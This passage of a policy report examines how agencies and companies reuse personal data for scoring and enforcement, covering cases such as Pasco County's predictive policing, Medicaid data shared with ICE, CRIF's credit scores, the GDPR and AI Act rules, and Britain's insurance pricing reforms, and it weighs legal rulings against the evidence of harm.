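In November 2023, Telangana's High Court ruled that two of at least five women who had petitioned it were entitled to food. The two then had to wait for new cards. When the state invited applications for these cards in January 2024, it was still using Samagra Vedika to assess the applications.

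### Pasco County's lists of likely offenders

In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began a programme it called intelligence-led policing. Deputies kept a list of "prolific offenders" and repeatedly visited them at home. A separate system combined the office's own files with school records and child-welfare records on neglect and abuse to flag schoolchildren who might become criminals.

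The criteria were fixed rules in a written manual. Techdirt reports in *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* that one D grade in a semester, or three or four absences in a quarter, marked a child as at risk. Being the victim of a personal crime also counted. These facts may well correlate with later arrests, and a school could use them to find pupils who need help. The sheriff's office treated them as reasons to suspect the same children. This reuse illustrates Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, since a family that tells a school or a social worker about abuse doesn't expect to make its child a suspect.

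In 2022, a spokeswoman for the office told a news outlet that the programme connected past offenders "with resources to break the cycle of recidivism" and had reduced crime, Reason (2024) reports. Former deputies and residents, however, told the Tampa Bay Times that deputies used minor violations of local property rules to punish their targets, and body camera footage supported their accounts.

The Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, sued the sheriff on behalf of four people, and the case ended just before trial in December 2024. According to Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), the sheriff admitted that the programme had led to repeated violations of the constitution and promised never to resume it. The admissions covered home visits that went beyond what an ordinary visitor may do, harassment of people because of what their relatives had done, and the lack of any fair procedure for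 those on the list. The office also paid US$105,000, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The office still said publicly that it would never apologise for keeping the community safe and that a court had found its written policies constitutional.

The settlement left open whether the sheriff's office could lawfully use school or child-welfare records to draw up its lists, although it is sometimes cited as a ruling against police use of school data. The lawsuit was mostly about what deputies did at people's doors. The US Department of Justice later reached a separate settlement with the Pasco school district over discrimination against disabled pupils, including in referrals to the police. Campaigners welcomed that agreement but acknowledged in SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* that it did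 not directly address the sheriff's programme.

The office used outside data about children and claimed to have reduced crime, but it offered no comparison that could isolate the effect of those data or of the programme. There is stronger evidence that the programme's objective shifted, since it was meant to stop people reoffending but ended up harassing them and their families. However, that evidence concerns visits to people on the offender list, who were selected mainly from police records. A researcher could test the school list by comparing the share of flagged children who went on to offend with the share among similar children who were not on it. Outsiders had trouble getting even basic documents. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the lawsuit, a Florida appeal court found that the sheriff's office had broken the state's public records law by withholding material on the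 programme.

### Health and aid records in immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For years, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), told patients that it used their personal information only to run its health programmes. From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a policy of not using such data to find people for deportation. In June 2025, CMS began sharing the data with ICE. A formal agreement in July gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the complaint summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

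ICE uses at least one tool that draws on these records, an app called ELITE built by the data company Palantir. It places potential targets on a map, shows a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Its sources include addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), of which CMS is part, according to internal material described in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The user guide, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives examples of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. The score could come from a fixed formula, but the description doesn't rule out a model that learned how far to trust each source. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir also has a US$30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a broader platform to track immigrants' movements. It is not clear whether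 that platform uses health data.

A group of states sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing of their data in August 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that nothing appeared "categorically unlawful" about immigration authorities obtaining such data, but he objected to the process. States, doctors and patients had relied on the old policy, so the agencies had to think through the consequences before reversing it, and he saw no sign that they had. They had not considered limiting ICE to the addresses of people in the country illegally, which ICE mainly seemed to want.

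The agencies then put their reasons in writing. In December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let them share the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. Judge Chhabria cited a statute under which information on the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. He called the agencies' explanations "hardly masterpieces" but found that they met the lenient legal standard for this basic information. He barred the agencies from sharing anything else from the 22 states in the case, including medical information and any data on citizens or permanent residents, because they could not explain what else they wanted or why.

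The two orders show how weak a promise about the use of data can be in American law. Patients had given their details under an assurance that nobody would use them for deportation. Because of that assurance, the agencies had to explain themselves, but once they had done so for the basic details, it no longer protected patients who had relied on it.

The December order set precise limits on data sharing, and officials violated them within days. On 7 January 2026, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including people in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Chhabria warned in April that the government could not use the data unless it was careful enough with them, and he paused the sharing in late May.

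More breaches came to light in July, as reported in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. CMS had accidentally sent the January dataset to ICE a second time. ICE deleted that copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the original. ICE had also passed the improperly shared data to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data as the government had instructed. An ICE official declared that the file had not been used for law enforcement, but added that the searches had shown how hard it was to guarantee that ICE had found every version. The judge could specify which columns and which people were off limits, but compliance depended on staff sending the correct file and being able to find every copy of any data shared by mistake.

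By autumn, the two sides were arguing over who counts as being in the country lawfully. The government wanted data on nearly everyone without permanent status. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that on 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the records of people with valid visas. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on people with temporary protected status or under the DACA programme, which shields some people who came to the country as children. But he was unsure how his order should apply to the DACA group and told the two sides to agree on its scope, according to a summary of Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. The injunction is preliminary, so the court has yet to give a final judgment on the sharing policy.

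Judges have so far let a similar plan for cash aid go ahead. In June 2026, HHS announced that it would open records on recipients of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) to other agencies, notably the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department (NCLEJ's *Coalition Challenges Dramatic Data Privacy Changes to Federal Assistance Program*). HHS said the purpose was "program integrity reviews or projects". Nonprofits suing in New York call that phrase vague and undefined in their complaint (EPIC's *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026)). The judge declined to block the plan because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to a summary of Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. A group of states sued separately in Washington, DC, and later widened their case to cover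 a September 2025 data transfer (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families*). That court also refused a preliminary injunction, on 28 September 2026 (Oregon Department of Justice's *TANF Data Sharing Threat* (2026)). Neither refusal is a final ruling on whether the sharing is lawful.

In September 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia won an order temporarily blocking the Department of Agriculture from demanding data on their food aid recipients, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Win Order Blocking USDA Demand for SNAP Recipients’ Data* (2025).

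Medicaid addresses are outside data by any definition, and the records have certainly undergone function creep. It is much less certain that ELITE has undergone objective creep, because the tool exists to find people for deportation and a better address helps it do that. ICE could easily measure the improvement by comparing how often its agents find the right person with and without the Medicaid addresses. The court orders contain no such figures because the judge did not need them to decide the case.

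Differing descriptions of the tool hint at a possible deliberate change in its objective. The Good Law Project, a British campaign group, quotes a description of it as a way of "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". Yet an ICE officer testified that it "tells you how many people are living in this area", and 404 Media reports that ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. If agents choose streets by the number of potential targets, they may be maximising arrests and giving less weight to how dangerous each person is. To test this, an investigator would need to know whom ICE arrested after using the map, what those people had done, and whether the pattern changed when ICE received the health data.

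The harm to Medicaid is better documented. State officials and health care providers told the court that immigrants were leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care out of fear. If patients also stop giving their real addresses, the records will become less useful to both Medicaid and ICE.

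## Court rulings and enforcement on reusing data for new purposes

Medicaid patients had only an agency's promise that immigration officers would not see their addresses, and the government could withdraw that promise by giving reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter. Anyone who collects personal data must state a purpose at the outset, and they and later users must keep to it unless an exception applies. The rule covers companies and most public bodies, so if any existing law prevents objective creep, this one seems the most likely to.

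### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new use is therefore allowed if it is compatible with the old one, and Article 6(4) lists five things an organisation must consider when deciding whether it is:

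1. any link between the original purpose and the new one
2. the context in which someone collected the data, especially the relationship between that organisation and the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal sensitive facts such as health or criminal convictions
4. the possible consequences for those people
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

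The list is open-ended, and its factors have no set weights. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database. The judges said that the factors reflect the need for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one, and that the new use must stay within what customers could legitimately expect.

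There are three main exceptions. People can consent to the new purpose. A national or EU law can authorise it if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as tax collection. Governments that link databases usually rely on such a law, although the Dutch SyRI legislation failed a similar proportionality test under human rights law. The GDPR also treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible with any original purpose, subject to safeguards. According to the preamble, statistical results must not be used to support decisions about particular people. A bank could use this exception to study how defaults vary with age, but not to score an applicant.

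Even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the processing still needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. An organisation that breaks these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What CRIF had on people

CRIF, the Austrian credit agency that used marketing addresses, scores people from 250 to 700 and sells the scores to phone companies, banks, energy suppliers and online shops. noyb, which is suing CRIF and has an interest in presenting it unfavourably, says the agency has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database. CRIF itself says it has no information on income or assets.

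noyb (2025) found AZ Direct, part of the German media group Bertelsmann, listed as a data source 2,114 times in the files that participants obtained from CRIF. Two other publishers, Compass-Verlag and DPIT, appeared 1,864 and 442 times. No other company appeared more than 93 times.

noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) traces many of the publishers' addresses to public registers of companies, land, trades and associations. The publishers passed only names, dates of birth and addresses to CRIF. They left out whether a person owns land or runs a business, which is probably a better indicator of their ability to pay. AZ Direct passed more than seven million records to CRIF but named a specific source for almost none of the 2,400 participants.

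The files also contained more than 28,000 scores. The averages noyb published don't obviously support its view that most scores depend mainly on addresses and only slightly on age and gender. The score rises by about 2.6 points per year of age, so a 40-year gap means a difference of about 104 points. Women average 25 points more than men. Linz, the lowest-scoring of the three cities in the analysis, averages 17 points less than the rest of Austria. In the same announcement, noyb describes age as apparently the greatest influence. Address could still matter a great deal, because noyb found significant differences within cities, but it gave no figures for them. The participants were volunteers and may differ from other Austrians.

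### Applying the compatibility test

The table applies the five factors to the trade between AZ Direct and CRIF. It is an illustration, and judges might weigh the facts differently.

| Factor | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Postal advertising and credit assessment both use addresses, but share little else | Against CRIF |
| Context and relationship | Most people have no dealings with AZ Direct, and it could not say where it got their data | Against CRIF |
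| Nature of the data | Name, address, sex and date of birth are ordinary data | For CRIF |
| Consequences | A low score can cost someone a phone, energy or loan contract | Against CRIF |
| Safeguards | A score is useful only if it stays attached to a named person, and CRIF seldom tells people about it | Against CRIF |

One complaint came from a man who had hired a service to arrange his energy contracts. In October 2023, the service filled in a supplier's form for him and within a minute received two emails, one welcoming him as a customer and the other rejecting him because of his credit rating. The rejection was much more trouble for him than any leaflets he might have received because of his address. According to his account in an official decision, which noyb (2025) published with the names redacted, the supplier had obtained a score of 403 from a credit agency.

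The third factor helps CRIF less than it appears to. An address is harmless when used to send mail, but a model can use it as a proxy for income, ethnic background or the behaviour of neighbours. The list does not mention proxies directly, so an organisation would have to consider them under the consequences. To do that properly, it would need to know how the model uses the address.

CRIF claims a legitimate interest in scoring people without their consent, and its clients have a good reason to avoid customers who won't pay. But that argument concerns the legal basis for the scoring, and one company's good reason for wanting data doesn't give another company the right to sell it for that purpose.

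### Five years of litigation

In March 2021, noyb complained about CRIF and AZ Direct to the Austrian data protection authority. According to noyb's timeline of a related German case, the authority had decided against AZ Direct by August 2022 and against CRIF by March 2023. The CRIF decision covered one person's data. The authority declared the processing unlawful but, according to noyb at the time, did not prohibit it because it was considering a general ban separately. The Federal Administrative Court later sided with noyb as well.

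In December 2023, noyb (2023) sued on behalf of seven people, accusing CRIF and AZ Direct of continuing the trade after the authority's decisions. CRIF replied, in a statement reproduced by the trade body BIIA, that it had voluntarily stopped using AZ Direct's addresses to assess creditworthiness on 17 October 2023 and now used them only to verify identity. Even by CRIF's account, it kept using the addresses in scores for over a year after the authority ruled against AZ Direct, and for at least six months after the ruling against CRIF.

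AZ Direct is the largest source of addresses in the 2025 files, and noyb (2025) also counted 2,814 address verifications from it, more than from any other source. This fits CRIF's claim about identity checks, but the files don't settle the disagreement because a record of where an address came from doesn't show whether it was used in the score.

MLex's *Credit agency CRIF faces Noyb legal action over Austrian ‘shadow registry’* (2026) reports that noyb filed for an injunction against CRIF on 9 June 2026 on behalf of consumers in general. Before that case had its first hearing, Austria's Supreme Court ruled against CRIF in three others, which the Viennese lawyer Robert Haupt had brought independently. noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof* links to the judgments, all dated 12 August 2026. According to noyb, they bar even collecting marketing data, so CRIF's promise to use the addresses only for identity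 checks may not be enough.

A similar complaint in Germany took about two years to decide. In December 2023, the Bavarian authority found that CRIF's German company had breached purpose limitation by obtaining data from the address trader Acxiom.

The Austrian ruling is narrower than noyb's announcement suggests. heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed credit scoring without any real information about payment behaviour and objected only to the trade in addresses. When noyb launched its own case in June, it argued that scoring people without any credit-relevant data was itself illegal. On heise online's account, the judgments weaken that argument but strengthen the one about addresses.

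CRIF may therefore be able to keep its model and change its suppliers. Compass-Verlag appears in the files almost as often as AZ Direct, and it told noyb that it also holds a credit agency licence and so passes on data without changing their purpose. CRIF's clients are another possible source. CRIF (2025) wrote to them recommending a privacy notice under which they would send CRIF the data it needs for identity and credit checks. Under the same notice, CRIF would also process the data for its own purposes "as a credit agency and address publisher" (in translation). If a phone company gives this notice to a new customer, CRIF can argue that it received the address for credit checks from the start. A court might not accept that one clause settles the matter, but the argument is better than the one CRIF had for marketing data.

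The same letter, written before the Supreme Court ruled, assures clients that neither the data protection authority nor a court had ever objected to CRIF's scoring procedure. But the authority had found more than two years earlier that CRIF obtained the data unlawfully. Both statements can be true if "scoring procedure" means only the calculation, not the data that go into it.

CRIF also says its score is very effective at limiting the risk of default and follows verifiable scientific principles, but the letter contains no figures. The second question of the three-part test therefore remains unanswered, since nobody outside CRIF knows how well the score predicts default with and without addresses. A researcher with access to CRIF's records could start by comparing how well scores predicted missed payments before and after the change CRIF says it made in October 2023. This comparison would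 be uninformative if CRIF replaced AZ Direct's addresses with identical ones from another source.

The third question is also open. In January 2026, noyb said it had almost finished comparing the scores with participants' actual finances, with help from a professor of financial mathematics, and that the scores seemed to have little to do with those finances. The comparison could embarrass CRIF, but income isn't the same as default risk, since many people with low incomes never pay late. To show a shift, noyb would need to know who later failed to pay.

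Victims of the data trade don't have to prove any of this to get compensation. If noyb wins its planned class action, it expects about €500 for each person CRIF unlawfully scored or included in its database. That would be €3.5 billion for seven million people, but only those who sign up can receive anything. The prospect of such a claim may deter companies more than the authority's decisions did.

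### Social scoring under the AI Act

Another European law takes account of what happens to people as well as where the data came from. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. A system falls under the ban if its score leads to either of two results:

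- detrimental treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- detrimental treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's behaviour

The ban has applied to companies as well as governments since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Austrian data protection authority (DSB) stresses in its guidance that the ban and the GDPR apply side by side, so an AI system that complies with one can still violate the other.

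The first part of the ban resembles a legal version of contextual integrity. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from facts such as whether a claimant has an internet connection. Another is an insurer that sets life insurance prices using customers' spending records from a bank, although those records have no bearing on eligibility. A credit agency that judges housing loan applicants by unrelated personal characteristics would also break the rule. Ordinary credit scoring based on income, spending and other financial circumstances falls outside the ban if those facts are relevant and the lender follows consumer protection law.

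It is hard to say what counts as "unrelated" under the ban. The website traces that Berg and colleagues studied, such as a shopper's email provider, correlate with default but come from a social setting that has nothing to do with credit. If a strong correlation made two contexts related, almost any feature that improved a model would pass, and the ban would do little about label bias. But ignoring correlation entirely could stop lenders from using data that help people with thin credit files. The guidelines rely mainly on relevance to a legitimate purpose, which leaves much of the decision to regulators and courts.

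It is also unclear whether CRIF's scoring procedure counts as an AI system. The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and CRIF has not published enough about its method for outsiders to tell whether this exclusion applies.

### The limit on combining data and the Cologne ruling

Large platforms can obtain outside data without buying it because they run several services. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to a few companies designated as gatekeepers, including Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its core services with data from its other services or from other companies unless the user was given a real choice and consented. It also may not use data from a core service in other services that it provides separately. The off-site data that Meta withheld in the advertising experiment by Wernerfelt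 and colleagues would fall under this article.

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. Meta had made European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised adverts. The Commission objected that Meta did not offer users who refused to have their data combined an equivalent service that used less of it.

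A month later, a German court considered whether the same article applies to AI training. Meta planned to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users from 27 May 2025, unless they objected. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest under the GDPR, partly because the posts were already public and users could opt out. It also found no forbidden combination of data, because Meta would put the posts into the same training set without linking a particular user's data from different services.

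This was a preliminary finding in urgent proceedings, and the judges acknowledged that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the article on this point. The consumer centre took the broader view that mixing data from two services in one training set is itself a combination.

The court's reading fits scoring models fairly well. For a model to use someone's Instagram activity to predict how they will behave on Facebook, someone has to link the two accounts. The theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise compares models given more or less information about the same person. A language model can learn from both sources without such links, so on this reading a gatekeeper could pool large amounts of personal data for training without asking anyone. It is unclear whether that would cause objective creep, since a general-purpose model has no single intended outcome against which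 to define a shift.

### The American Privacy Act

The United States has no general law on purpose limitation for companies, though some states have rules for particular industries, such as Colorado's on insurance data. Federal agencies are subject to one, the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids them to disclose a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The Act covers records that an agency looks up by name or another personal identifier, and it protects citizens and permanent residents.

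Two of the Act's exceptions matter most here. Employees may see their own agency's records if they need them for their duties. An agency may also share records for a "routine use", which it must announce publicly and which must be compatible with the purpose of collection. This second exception resembles the European test, but an agency can write its own routine uses, and the Act doesn't list factors for judging compatibility as Article 6(4) does.

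The first exception became important in 2025, when the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led at first by Elon Musk, sought access to databases across the government. These included databases at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds sensitive records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. Unions and others sued in New York. Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025 and ruled on 20 October 2026 that OPM had broken the law.

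Trujillo (2026) describes the decision in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that represents the plaintiffs. The judge found that OPM had violated one provision on disclosing records between agencies and another on keeping records secure and confidential. She also rejected the government's explanation, writing that the record did not support a finding that "the pursuit of a modernization agenda" had led OPM to give about 20 DOGE agents such broad and rapid access.

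That finding matters for chosen shifts because an agency can describe almost any new use of data as modernisation. Here, the judge compared the stated purpose with what officials had done and decided that the purpose did not explain their actions. Few other rulings in this area go that far.

The ruling's practical effect is less clear. By the time it came, many of the DOGE agents had left the government and OPM had withdrawn their access. Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. If anyone copied the records, an order to delete them could be hard to carry out in full. ICE had this problem with Medicaid files, when it could not be sure of finding every version. Other courts have been more willing to let access continue. In June 2025, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to see Social Security records while a similar lawsuit went on.

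The disclosure itself was the violation, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that DOGE had put the records into a model, let alone that a model had begun to track something new. On the three-part test, the case therefore shows at most that officials gained access to outside data.

### Binding trained models to a purpose

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, but a trained model may no longer contain any. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' recordings to recognise signs of depression in a voice. If nobody can recover a patient's data from the model, the GDPR doesn't restrict passing the model itself on to others. An insurer or employer could buy it and use it on job applicants. The GDPR would then protect the applicants' recordings, but it wouldn't hold the buyer to the purpose for which the patients gave theirs.

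In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a way to close this gap. Anyone who trains a model would have to define its purpose beforehand, and nobody could use the model for anything else. The restriction would apply even if the training data were anonymous. They argue that individual data rights can't deal with the power companies gain from controlling trained models, because that power extends over whole groups of people, including many whose data was never used in training.

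European regulators have already closed part of the gap. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, later use of it can also be unlawful. But if the model is anonymous, the Board said, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation and the original breach doesn't carry over. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would matter most for anonymous models.

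In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as photos from accounts that users had closed. The company had misled people about how it used their pictures. The order shows that a regulator can treat a model as part of the wrongdoing, but it was based on the company's deception and didn't set a general limit on reuse.

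One objection to the proposal is that it doesn't suit general-purpose models, which companies build so that others can find new uses for them. A developer asked to state such a model's purpose in advance could only write something like "processing text". A rule that accepted this answer would have no effect on these models, while a stricter rule would prohibit them. The proposal works better for a model that predicts one thing, such as depression or loan default.

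Companies would also choose how to word a model's declared purpose. A lender could declare "managing customer relationships" as the purpose of a credit model and later use it to find people who tend to pay late fees. Regulators already face this problem with data, and nothing suggests that models would be easier to regulate. Restrictions would also hinder some valuable reuse. If a hospital model turned out to detect a second disease, its developer would have to seek permission or train a new model.

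A more basic weakness is that the proposal covers function creep but would miss objective creep. A credit score that begins to track neighbourhoods would still comply, because its operator sells it as a credit score. The rule would come closer to catching objective creep if operators also had to declare the intended outcome and the label used in training, and test how far the two diverge whenever they added data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier were trying to solve a different problem, but their proposal would at least create a document in which to record this information.

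### The Digital Omnibus

While these scholars want to extend purpose limitation, the European Commission has proposed to relax it. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR along with several other digital laws. In a newsletter the following month, the DSB (2025) listed the main changes, four of which matter here:

- Data about a person would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify that person.
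- Organisations would no longer have to apply the Article 6(4) compatibility test in certain cases.
- Organisations could process sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems.
- An organisation could refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the request served purposes unrelated to data protection.

Archiving, research and statistics, which the GDPR already treats favourably, are exempt from the test. But the Commission's proposal defines scientific research broadly enough to include work that serves a commercial interest, so a company that trained a model on old customer records might call this research and skip the five factors. The proposal would also state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, with a right for people to object. That would put into the GDPR roughly what the Cologne court accepted for Meta. The allowance for sensitive data would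 require developers to try to keep such data out and remove what they found, unless that took disproportionate effort.

The new definition of personal data could have the widest effect on model training. If a hospital replaced names with codes and sent the records to a developer that couldn't reverse them, the developer might fall outside the GDPR, including its limits on reusing data for new purposes. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt this definition. The Commission says the package would simplify the rules and reduce costs and legal uncertainty for European companies.

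The seemingly minor change to access requests could make cases like CRIF's harder to investigate. The requests for CRIF's files came through a campaign group that was considering a class action and wanted to study how the scores work. A credit agency could argue that such requests serve litigation or research and have little to do with protecting personal data. A regulator might well reject the argument, but the delay would still help the agency.

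The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, settled its position on 21 October 2026. The Omnibus can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, which may differ considerably from the Commission's proposal. Until then, the current compatibility rules apply to AI training.

### Lawful data can still mislead a model

None of these laws requires anyone to check what a model's scores measure. Suppose CRIF gives an address in one part of Vienna a lower score than an address in another. The score is unlawful if CRIF buys the addresses from a marketing firm, but it may be lawful if a phone company supplies the same addresses under a suitable privacy notice. The model receives the same input and produces the same score either way, so any shift away from measuring ability to pay would be equally large.

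The strongest evidence in earlier sections of shifts in objective comes from data that purpose limitation would barely restrict, such as the hospital's own orders, which Epic's sepsis model used. A European health insurer could argue convincingly that using past claims to plan care is compatible with its reason for collecting them, yet spending records skewed the predictions of the model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested.

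Purpose limitation still has some preventive effect. Data from a distant sector is more likely to contain features whose relation to the intended outcome nobody has studied, and the rule can keep an organisation from obtaining that data and being misled by it. The rule also protects interests other than accuracy, such as people's ability to give one company their address without every other company learning it, so a breach is wrong even if the resulting score is highly accurate.

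Some European rules do address whether data are relevant. The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Germany's data protection act bars scores calculated from address data alone and requires a scientifically recognised method, although a German court has questioned whether the GDPR allows such a national rule. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from using social networks as a source. The directive covers loans, so it wouldn't help the man whose energy supplier turned him away.

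Even a test of relevance can miss label bias, because past arrests are relevant to future arrests, and past medical spending to future spending. To notice the bias, a regulator would have to ask what the label stands for and then examine how the model uses each feature.

Recent Austrian rulings make such an examination harder for the people concerned. On 11 June 2026, the country's Supreme Administrative Court decided that the macroeconomic statistics a credit agency feeds into its scoring algorithm are not in themselves personal data. It overturned an earlier finding that the agency should have disclosed them to the man it had scored, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. If the same reasoning applied to average default rates by district, a person could learn which address the agency held but not what it had inferred from the neighbourhood.

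Under a different part of the GDPR, people can sometimes demand an explanation of the logic behind a score. A ruling from the same day, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), confirms that this right applies only when an automated decision has serious effects. A credit score can count as such a decision if it plays a decisive role in what another company decides. But CRIF maintains that its scores are not decisive for its clients, and in its letter it reminds them that their duty to inform people depends on whether the scores are decisive. Someone who wants to know why an energy company refused them may therefore first have to show how much the company relied on the score, which only the company and the agency know.

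## Before-and-after evidence on rules for insurance and advertising data

Insurance regulators can see the prices people pay and can order companies to hand over records, so it is often possible to compare prices before and after a rule changes. Regulators have tried three kinds of rule. Some ban an input, such as a credit score. Others limit the price, which is the output in insurance. Colorado currently does neither and requires insurers to document and test their models.

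### Pricing loyalty in Britain

When British home and motor insurers priced partly on how likely a customer was to stay, this was a full chosen shift only if outside data made it possible. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, looked into the practice after an earlier review found that long-standing home insurance customers paid much more than newer ones. Its 2019 market study found that insurers' pricing models used anywhere from under 50 to over 400 factors. The ones that firms used to set the final price or the profit margin included:

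- credit scores and credit search history, from credit agencies
- a home insurance customer's occupation, where they shop and what else they buy
- the customer's web browser, and the time of day and month in which they bought the policy

Most firms had retention models, which predict how many customers will renew at a given price. They also kept testing small price changes to see how customers reacted. Only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business.

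So insurers did use outside data, but they may not have needed it. An insurer already knows whether a policy renews automatically, and at least one firm charged higher margins to customers whose policies did. Insurers knew very little about customers on products they no longer sold and, according to the study, may have raised these customers' prices by the same amount every year, which requires no model. The study doesn't compare retention models with and without outside data, so the second question of the three-part test remains unanswered.

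The third question is easier to answer than usual, because insurers told the regulator how they set their margins. For a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 on average, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *Technical Annex* (2025). In 2018, six million policyholders paid high prices relative to their risk, which cost them £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each. In the regulator's consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices showed some sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience.

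### The renewal price rule

Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has barred insurers from charging a renewing home or motor customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. It also made automatic renewal easier to cancel and required a senior manager at each firm to confirm every year that the firm complies.

Suppose a customer pays £300 for car insurance, and a model predicts that she would accept £380 next year. If the insurer would quote £320 to a new customer with the same car and driving record, £320 is now the most it can charge her. It could charge her £380 only by quoting new customers £380 too, and most of them would then go elsewhere. The insurer can keep the model and all the data and still predict that she will stay, but that prediction is now less valuable.

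Insurers may still set different margins for different groups of customers, as long as new and renewing customers in each group pay the same. The FCA accepts that insurers can still earn higher margins on long-standing customers on average, because people who chose a policy for reasons other than price are more likely to stay.

### The regulator's evaluation

Three years later, the FCA's economists tested whether the rule had worked. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) used about a tenth of the policies that 16 home and 13 motor insurance firms sold between January 2019 and March 2024.

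| Average price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

The gap in average price between existing and new home insurance customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17, but nearly all of the fall came from higher prices for new customers. Existing customers paid only 49 pence less, though they still gained in real terms because inflation was high in the later period. The averages also cover different people with different homes, and can't show what prices would have been without the rule.

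In motor insurance, new customers already paid more than existing ones, and the gap grew from £20.76 to £109.19. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because new motor customers are riskier and the old prices hid the difference. That is reasonable, but we can't learn much from the gap alone if either narrowing or widening can count as a success, depending on the market.

The expected margin, which is the share of the price left after expected claims, is a better measure because it takes risk into account. Before the rule, it rose the longer a customer had stayed. Afterwards it was still higher for long-standing customers, but it rose much less. This change is the most direct evidence that insurers moved back towards pricing risk. The evidence is imperfect because several firms changed how they calculated expected claims during the period, and because the FCA asked for those figures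 only from 2021, which leaves little data from before the rule.

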